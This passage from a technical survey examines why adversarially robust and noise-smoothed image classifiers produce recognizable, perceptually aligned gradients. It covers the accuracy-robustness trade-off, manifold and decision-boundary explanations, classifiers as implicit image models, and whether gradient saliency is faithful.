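The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For any image, the smoothed classifier's prediction provably stays the same within a certain L2 distance. Large adversarially trained networks had no such guarantee at the time.

Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photos with added noise of σ = 0.5, half the full brightness range. They altered a starting photo, within an L2 distance of 40, to maximize the target class's raw score averaged over noise, estimating the gradient from 20 noisy copies at each step. The resulting images resembled the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network, while a standard network gave a grainy version of the starting photo. Maximizing the raw score gave more convincing images than minimizing the error on the target label, much as Simonyan and colleagues had found for standard networks.

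With light smoothing (σ = 0.25), the search scattered features of the class across the image, while with heavier smoothing (σ = 1) it tended to produce a single coherent object. Some images at σ = 0.5 were still incoherent, including one with several overlapping solar dishes.

Smoothing trains the network on noisy images and also averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image at each step of the search. Fort and Whitaker relied on similar averaging to get pictures from standard CLIP models. Kaur and colleagues compared the smoothed network with a standard one that had neither the noisy training nor the averaging, so their comparison cannot separate the two effects.

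Tsipras and colleagues mention two earlier results on handwritten digits that were obtained without adversarial training. Ross and Doshi-Velez penalized the input gradient during training, which made the gradients easier to interpret and made targeted adversarial examples resemble the target class. Goodfellow saw the same resemblance in adversarial examples for ordinarily trained radial basis function classifiers, the type that random noise had not fooled.

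### How much robustness it takes

In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained WideResNet-28-10 models on CIFAR-10 with L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The table shows their accuracy on ordinary photos and under a ten-step attack.

| Training budget | Ordinary photos | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
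| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The gradients lined up with the photo even in the network trained against changes of 1/255, which is one brightness level. Aggarwal and colleagues then altered test photos to increase the networks' error, changing each pixel by up to 32/255. The standard network's images became noisier, while those of the adversarially trained networks often came to resemble another class, such as a dog that had started as a cat. So a network can have readable gradients with almost no loss of accuracy and still fail against most attacks of 8/255.

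This seems to conflict with the study of eighteen networks by Salvatore and colleagues, in which a classifier with 43% robust accuracy produced no recognizable samples. But Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and stopped as soon as the network was confident. Aggarwal and colleagues started from a photo and could change each value by at most an eighth of the brightness range, so most of the cat's outline remained when the dog appeared. Editing an animal already in the picture probably requires less information from the gradient than producing one from noise.

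Aggarwal and colleagues also tested how well a ResNet50 trained to classify bird species could locate the bird in each photo. With ordinary training, its box overlapped the true one by more than half in 60.4% of photos. Adversarial training raised this to 77.9% with a budget of 0.5, but only to 69.9% with a budget of 2. The test measures which parts of a photo the network relies on, which is related to how readable its gradients are but not the same thing.

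*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that the perceptual alignment of gradients peaks at an intermediate level of robustness and then declines. *MAGIC* (2022) generates images from a classifier adversarially trained with a small perturbation budget, because such a classifier keeps high accuracy on ordinary photos.

### The cost in accuracy

With the larger budgets common in this research, the cost is substantial. Engstrom and colleagues measured it for ResNet-50s trained with an L2 budget of 3.0, using attacks of the same size:

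| Dataset | Training | Ordinary photos | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet | adversarial | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet | standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 57.90% | 35.16% |

Herdt and colleagues' pair of ResNet50s showed almost the same gap on ImageNet. Santurkar and colleagues generated pictures with a robust ImageNet classifier that was right only 45% of the time, so a network does not have to classify well to produce good images.

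Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images more as the perturbation budget grows. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Tsipras and colleagues' network fell from 92.2% with ordinary training to 89.6% with an L∞ budget of 2/255, 86.5% with 4/255 and 79.6% with 8/255. Aggarwal and colleagues' wider network lost much less at 8/255, so the size of the loss also depends on the network and how it is trained. The effect can reverse when there are few training images. On small subsets of MNIST, adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary digits, much as extra training data would.

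Tsipras and colleagues proved that in some problems no training method can avoid the trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and each of d weak features is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.6% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 matches it more than 99.99% of the time.

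An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.08 can shift every weak feature by 2η toward the wrong label. Their average then almost always has the wrong sign. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.08 cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature stays 95% accurate under attack.

Adversarial training finds that second classifier. For a linear classifier with weights w, the worst attack lowers the score for the correct label by ε‖w‖₁, the same sum as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.04 to that score on average but lets the attack subtract 0.08, so training drives the weight to zero. A unit of weight on the strong feature adds 0.9, more than the 0.08 the attack can subtract, so training keeps it.

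In this problem, any classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data is at most 19% accurate under the attack, however much data it learns from. The theorem does not show that photos have this structure, but the relabeling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that they partly do.

### What the images say about a network

Engstrom and colleagues point out that they can drop the prior from the search when the network is robust, so the image depends only on the network and the starting point. But adversarial training is itself a prior, as in the title of their paper, "Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations". Researchers choose a perturbation budget that covers changes people ignore, so the human preference enters during training instead of during the search.

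As a result, the images describe the robust network, not the standard one. Given the difference in their ImageNet accuracies, the standard ResNet-50 must be right and the robust one wrong on at least 18% of the test photos. The two networks were also trained separately, so their units do not correspond, and a clear image from a unit of the robust network gives no direct information about any unit of the standard one. In the problem with the strong and weak features, activation maximization on the robust classifier would change only the strong feature, although a standard classifier gets most of its accuracy from the weak ones.

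The images are more useful for comparing robust networks with one another. Allen-Zhu and Li visualized the lower layers of an adversarially trained network twice, once after training only those layers and once after training the whole network. When trained alone, the lower layers learned features that overfitted to complex signals in the photos. Training them together with the later layers corrected this.

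None of these studies tested whether people understand a robust network's units better than a standard network's. The evidence for this claim is published pictures, many of them from randomly chosen units or classes. Two human studies address related questions but don't settle this one. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that size by itself does not make a vision model easier to interpret. It cites an earlier study by Borowski and colleagues, who found that natural images explain a network's activations better than feature visualizations do.

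Gradient ascent on an adversarially trained classifier can produce recognizable images that show the classifier learned the wrong features. Santurkar and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier with an L∞ budget to tell horses from zebras, then maximized the horse score on photos of zebras. The zebras did not turn into convincing horses. The classifier appeared to associate horses with blue sky, probably because the task was so easy that it could rely on backgrounds. When the classifier was trained with an L2 budget instead, maximizing the horse score changed the zebras' stripes, as intended.

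## Why robust models have recognizable gradients

Adversarial training penalizes a network for changing its answer near a training photo. The training objective has no term for what the input gradient should look like, yet the gradient becomes recognizable. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju argue that robust training mainly removes a network's sensitivity to changes that move an image off the data manifold, so the remaining gradient points along the manifold.

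### Sensitivity and the direction of the gradient

The manifold is nearly flat close to a photo x that lies on it, so any small change u to the photo splits into a part along the manifold and a perpendicular part, u_off. The gradient of a unit's activation a(x) splits the same way, and its off-manifold part is ∇_off a(x).

To measure off-manifold robustness, add Gaussian noise u with standard deviation σ to the photo. Then compare how much the activation changes under the off-manifold part of the noise with how much it changes under all of it:

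ρ₁ = E[(a(x + u_off) − a(x))²] / E[(a(x + u) − a(x))²]

To measure how well the gradient follows the manifold, take the share of its squared length that points off it:

ρ₂ = ‖∇_off a(x)‖² / ‖∇a(x)‖²

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju prove that ρ₁ and ρ₂ become equal as σ shrinks to zero. For a small change u, a(x + u) − a(x) ≈ ∇a(x) · u. Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives σ²‖∇a(x)‖², because the cross terms between independent noise values average to zero. The same steps for u_off give σ²‖∇_off a(x)‖², and σ² cancels in the ratio.

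Suppose an image has only two pixels and the second is zero in every photo, so the manifold is the horizontal axis. Let the activation be

a(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ + 10x₂²

At x = (0, 0) the gradient is (1, 3), so ρ₂ = 9/10. The noise ratio is (9 + 300σ²)/(10 + 300σ²), which is 0.9003 for σ = 0.01, 0.92 for σ = 0.1 and 0.997 for σ = 1, so the two measures agree only for small noise. A step of gradient ascent on this unit moves the image three times as far off the manifold as along it. For a second unit with activation x₁ + 0.3x₂, both ratios are 0.08, and a step moves the image mostly along the manifold.

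The theorem holds for any smooth unit, however the network was trained, so it does not by itself explain why robust models have readable gradients. It leaves open why robust training should reduce sensitivity off the manifold more than along it. The theorem also concerns gradients at photos, while activation maximization often starts from noise.

### The gradient of the best possible classifier

One reason to expect such gradients comes from the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate classifier possible given perfect knowledge of how images of each class are distributed. If the classes are equally common, its probability for class c is p(x | c) divided by the sum of p(x | k) over all classes k. Off the manifold, all these densities are zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the paper adds a little noise to spread the densities over the whole space.

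The gradient of the classifier's log-probability is

∇log p(c | x) = ∇log p(x | c) − Σ_k p(k | x) ∇log p(x | k)

Every term on the right points along the manifold, so their sum does too.

The formula also shows which parts of an image the classifier ignores. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the background is unrelated to the animal. Then log p(x | c) is the sum of an animal term, which depends on the class, and a background term, which does not. The formula adds the gradient of the background term once, then subtracts it for each class k, weighted by p(k | x). These weights add up to 1, so the background term cancels and the gradient is zero on the background pixels. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju call the informative part of an image the signal and the rest the distractor, and they prove that the Bayes-optimal gradient lies on the signal manifold. They hypothesize that people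 find a gradient readable exactly when it lies on this manifold.

Not every dataset allows this split. Ordinary MNIST has no distractor because the background is blank. A dataset that mixes everyday photos with pictures of deep space has none either, because the background reveals the class.

The hypothesis also conflicts with the idea of non-robust features. In the earlier example, the most accurate classifier gave a faint, static-like pattern 40 times the weight of a smooth one. The faint pattern predicts the label, so it is part of the signal, but people cannot recognize anything in the resulting gradient.

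Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every image changes the best weights to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for the smooth pattern and 0.1/(0.0025 + 0.25) = 0.4 for the faint one. The smooth pattern then makes up about 80% of the gradient's squared length, but accuracy on clean images falls from 99% to 85%. So the best classifier for slightly noisy images can have a readable gradient even when the best classifier for clean images does not, though it is less accurate on clean images, as adversarially trained networks are.

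Staying on the manifold may not be enough for a meaningful change either. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) search an image generator's internal settings for realistic edits that change a classifier's answer. They report that searches along the generator's manifold can still get stuck at adversarial images on it when distance is measured with pixels or a standard network's features. To avoid this, they measure distance with a robust network's features.

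### How a uniform penalty acts unevenly

Methods for making networks robust do not distinguish between directions. The simplest to analyse adds a penalty on the squared length of the gradient to the training error. Because the on-manifold and off-manifold parts are at right angles, the objective splits in two:

[error on photos + λ‖∇_on a(x)‖²] + λ‖∇_off a(x)‖²

The error depends on how the network responds to photos, which differ from one another only along the manifold. Shrinking the on-manifold gradient raises the error by making photos harder to tell apart, but the off-manifold gradient can shrink without this effect. Adversarial training resembles a penalty on the length of the error's gradient, because the worst change to a photo within L2 distance ε raises the error by approximately ε times that length.

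The effect can be calculated exactly for a linear unit with a squared error. If the images vary independently along each direction, the penalty multiplies the best weight for a direction with variance v by v/(v + λ). With λ = 0.01, a direction with a variance of 1 keeps 99% of its weight and one with a variance of 0.0001 keeps 1%. Where the variance is zero, the best weight is zero, so the penalty also removes the random initial weights that ordinary training leaves unchanged.

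In a deep network, the same weights determine both parts of the gradient, so training cannot adjust the two parts separately. The argument also assumes that the data manifold and the signal manifold are the same. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju therefore rely on measurements to support their claim.

### What trained networks do

The researchers trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 at many levels of robustness, using a gradient penalty, randomized smoothing, adversarial training and a penalty on how much noise changes the output. To estimate the manifold, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and then rebuilds it. Slightly changing each number gives one direction in pixel space, and they treated these 128 directions as the directions along the manifold at that image. They then added random changes of a fixed size, either along these directions or at right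 angles to them, and measured how much the classifier's output changed.

To judge without asking people whether a classifier's gradient was readable, researchers compared it with the score from a diffusion model, an image generator of the same kind as Stable Diffusion. The score, ∇log p(x), is the direction in which an image becomes more probable, and is unrelated to a classifier's class scores. If D(x, σ) is the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image behind a noisy image x with noise level σ, the score is (D(x, σ) − x)/σ². The researchers then used LPIPS, a standard measure of perceptual similarity that compares two images by their activations in an AlexNet, to measure how alike the score and the classifier's gradient looked.

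| Regime | Response off the manifold | Response along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | strong | strong | high | unlike the score |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | weaker than along it | nearly unchanged | high | most like the score |
| Excessive robustness | weak | weak | falls steeply | less like the score |

With little or no regularization, the networks responded more to random changes off the manifold than to random changes along it. Stronger regularization at first reduced only the off-manifold response. Once the on-manifold response started to fall, accuracy fell too, as expected from the split objective. All the methods showed this pattern.

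The crossover between the two responses is a weaker result than it looks, because a network can be "more robust off the manifold" on this test and still have a gradient that points mostly off it. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 2,944 directions lead off a 128-dimensional manifold. If random changes of the same size have equal effects on and off the manifold, 2,944/3,072, or 96%, of the gradient's squared length points off it. That share falls to half only when the off-manifold response is about a fifth of the on-manifold one.

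On ImageNet, similarity to the score also rose with robustness in ready-made adversarially trained networks. In another experiment, the letter "A" was placed above or below each MNIST digit as a known distractor. A standard ResNet18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in a robust ResNet18.

The paper acknowledges that it has no rigorous explanation of why robust training produces off-manifold robustness. The diffusion model's score is only a stand-in for the Bayes-optimal gradient, which nobody can compute for photos. The model's noise level was chosen before the comparison to make the score look best to the eye, so the comparison partly measures how much a gradient looks like a picture.

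### Distance to the decision boundary

An older explanation does without a manifold. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of w · x. The distance from an image to its decision boundary is

|w · x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos δ|

where δ is the angle between the image and the gradient w. For images of a given length, then, being far from the boundary and having a gradient that resembles the image are the same thing. Etmann and colleagues call this quantity the alignment.

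The gradient may resemble the photo only slightly. A 224 × 224 photo whose values typically lie a quarter of the brightness range from mid-grey has a length of about 97 as a vector. If the decision boundary is 0.25 away, the cosine between the gradient and the photo is 0.0026, which is typical of a random direction. At a distance of 3, the perturbation limit in much of the ImageNet work, the cosine rises to 0.03, but the gradient is still almost perpendicular to the photo.

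The identity also holds for networks with rectified linear units and no constant terms (biases), as long as the network is close enough to linear between the photo and the boundary. The gradient is then that of the difference between the two highest class scores. Biases add a term that weakens the link.

Etmann and colleagues tested this by penalizing the gradient during training, using seven penalty strengths for a ResNet50 on ImageNet and sixteen for networks on MNIST. As the median distance to the decision boundary increased, the median alignment rose on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. For single images, alignment and distance were highly correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. The median inner product of photo and gradient on ImageNet was near zero, so a gradient was about as likely to point slightly away from its photo as toward it.

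Under this account, a gradient should resemble the photo it is computed for. The account explains less about activation maximization, where the gradient has to add features of a class that the image does not yet show.

### Classifiers as implicit models of images

A third line of explanation treats the classifier as an unintended model of which images are probable. Srinivas and Fleuret take it from Bridle (1990) and from Grathwohl and colleagues (2020). Read the raw score S_c(x) as the logarithm of an unscaled joint probability of the image and the class. The implied probability of the image alone is then proportional to Σ_k exp(S_k(x)), and

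S_c(x) = log p(c | x) + log p(x) + constant

Maximizing a raw class score therefore raises both the class probability and the image's probability under the implicit model. This gives plain activation maximization a built-in prior, and the quality of the picture depends on how good that prior is.

Ordinary training does nothing to make a classifier's implicit density model of images accurate. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves the class probabilities, and so the training error, unchanged. But it changes the gradient of each score by ∇g(x), which can be anything. The paper also found that the implicit model of a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-100 gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, so a search that increases this density should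 end in noise.

They then trained some networks with score matching, which improves the implicit model by moving the gradient of its log-density toward that of the real image distribution, and others with a reversed version, which worsens the model by moving the gradient away. They generated images from each network by gradient ascent on a class score, starting from random inputs, and had an independently trained classifier label the images.

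| Training | Accuracy on test photos | Generated images that the other classifier labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

None of the images looked realistic, but those from the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks were smoother and less noisy. Srinivas and Fleuret were surprised that the plain gradient penalty beat the method designed to improve the density, and they leave this unexplained. With 100 classes, guessing would be right 1% of the time, so the first row shows that even the noisier images from the ordinary network contained much that another network had learned to associate with the class. This supports the view that the noise is partly made of non-robust features.

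*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reading to adversarial training. It defines the energy as −S_c(x), so a probable image has low energy. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the attack raised the energy of images close to the photos, and the weight update then lowered it. Around a real photo, a standard network's energy was steep and lowest away from the photo, while a robust network's energy was flatter and lower.

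They plotted this landscape for one photo along two random directions. A random direction lies almost entirely off the manifold, so off-manifold robustness would make the landscape flat along it. The two accounts therefore partly describe the same thing.

Adversarial training had little effect on the implicit probability of the image alone, which drifted up and down. Zhu and colleagues therefore removed this term from the objective by optimizing the raw score instead of the log-probability, which improved the images. Kaur and colleagues saw a similar improvement with a smoothed network.

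Zhu and colleagues also tested whether training on noisy photos is enough or whether the search must also average gradients over noisy copies, a question Kaur's experiment left open. They trained networks on photos with added Gaussian noise and searched without averaging. With noise of 24/255, people could recognize cars, birds and ships. At 16/255 the outline of a ship was visible, and at 8/255 objects were hard to make out. Accuracy on clean photos was almost the same at all three noise levels. The pictures were poor, and the search adds a little noise at each step, but noisy training clearly helps even without averaging.

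Of the three accounts, only the density account predicts where a search should end, which is at the images the implicit model assigns the highest probability. But training shapes that model only near photos. None of the three explains why a robust network's gradient is already useful at an image of pure noise.

### Training for readable gradients

If readable gradients and robustness have a common cause, training a network for one should produce the other. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers on unaltered photos only, with an extra term in the error:

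error on photos + λ Σ_c [1 − cos(∇S_c(x), g(x, c))]

g(x, c) is a target direction that should turn photo x into class c. The cosine compares only directions, so it does not penalize the gradient's length. Three of the targets were the directions from x to a fixed photo of class c, to the average photo of the class, and to the nearest photo of the class. The fourth came from a diffusion model and was the score for class c minus the score for images in general, which by Bayes' rule equals ∇log p(c | x).

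The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks.

| Network and training | Ordinary photos | L2 attack, 0.5 | L∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, class-average targets | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| ResNet-18, diffusion targets | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial (L2) | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
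| Vision transformer, ordinary | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| Vision transformer, class-average targets | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
| Vision transformer, diffusion targets | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.1% |
| Vision transformer, adversarial (L2) | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |

Raising λ made the gradients more readable and the networks more robust. Against L2 attacks of size 1, the ResNet-18 with diffusion targets kept 30.43% accuracy, compared with 18.81% for the network adversarially trained at 0.5. Adding the term to existing adversarial training methods also improved robustness.

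It is less clear that readability itself improves robustness. Using one arbitrary photo per class as the target for every image gave 46.63% accuracy under the L2 attack, nearly as high as using the class average. If the gradient of S_c pointed from every image x toward a fixed picture r_c, the class score would depend only on the distance between x and r_c. The network would then compare images with stored templates, much like the radial basis function networks that random noise failed to fool in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment. Template matching could produce both the robustness and the readable gradients.

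Neither robustness nor recognizable gradients logically implies the other. Adding a shared function g(x) to all the class scores of a fragile network can make every raw-score gradient look natural without changing any predictions, so the network stays just as easy to attack. Ganz and colleagues avoid this trick because they set a different target for each class. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) steers an image generator with an adversarially trained classifier on the grounds that such a classifier's gradients resist arbitrary manipulation. This is true of the gradient of the training error, but adding a shared function changes a robust network's raw-score gradients as easily as a standard network's.

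*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also improved robustness, using maps of each photo's important pixels to imitate adversarial training, and finer maps helped more. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) improved robustness by aligning class gradients with the edges in a photo. Gradient size at each pixel correlated at +0.56 with the image's edges in robust networks and at −0.45 in standard ones, whose gradients were strongest in flat areas.

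### Whether readable gradients are faithful

A gradient can look sensible without showing what the network relies on. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether gradients identify informative pixels by ranking each image's pixels by the size of the gradient. They made one dataset that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another that kept only the bottom-ranked ones, trained a new network on each, and subtracted the bottom-ranked network's accuracy from the top-ranked network's. A positive difference means that larger gradients mark the more informative pixels.

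For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels. For adversarially trained ResNets, the pixels with the largest gradients were more informative, and the difference grew with the perturbation budget used in training.

Nobody knows for certain which pixels a network uses to classify photos, so Shah and colleagues built a dataset where the relevant pixels were known. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, with the halves in random order. Standard and robust networks were both 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both the square and the digit, while the robust networks' gradients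 highlighted only the digit.

When the digit was always at the top, the standard networks' gradients were correct too. Shah and colleagues conclude that a standard network's gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. They prove that this happens in a simplified case, where each input has ten blocks and the signal is in one of the first five. A very wide network with one hidden layer has a solution with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally strong on all five of those blocks and zero on the rest. In their experiment, after adversarial training, the same kind of network had a gradient that marked only the block that held the signal. They do not know how adversarial training suppresses the leakage.

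Leakage can occur without noise, since all five blocks are meaningful places to look. But it could add to the clutter in activation maximization. If a unit's gradient marks every position where a feature has ever appeared, the search will push the image toward showing the feature in all of them at once.

Srinivas and Fleuret are more sceptical of readable gradients. They argue that the gradient of a raw score describes the classifier's implicit model of images, which can change freely while the classifier's decisions stay the same. They used the gradients of four differently trained networks to choose the least important pixels for one ordinary ResNet, replaced those pixels with the image's average, and measured how much accuracy the ResNet lost. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks identified dispensable pixels better than the ResNet's own gradients did. A readable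 gradient from one network can thus be a better guide to another network's decisions than that network's own gradient, perhaps because both networks rely on the same objects in the photos.
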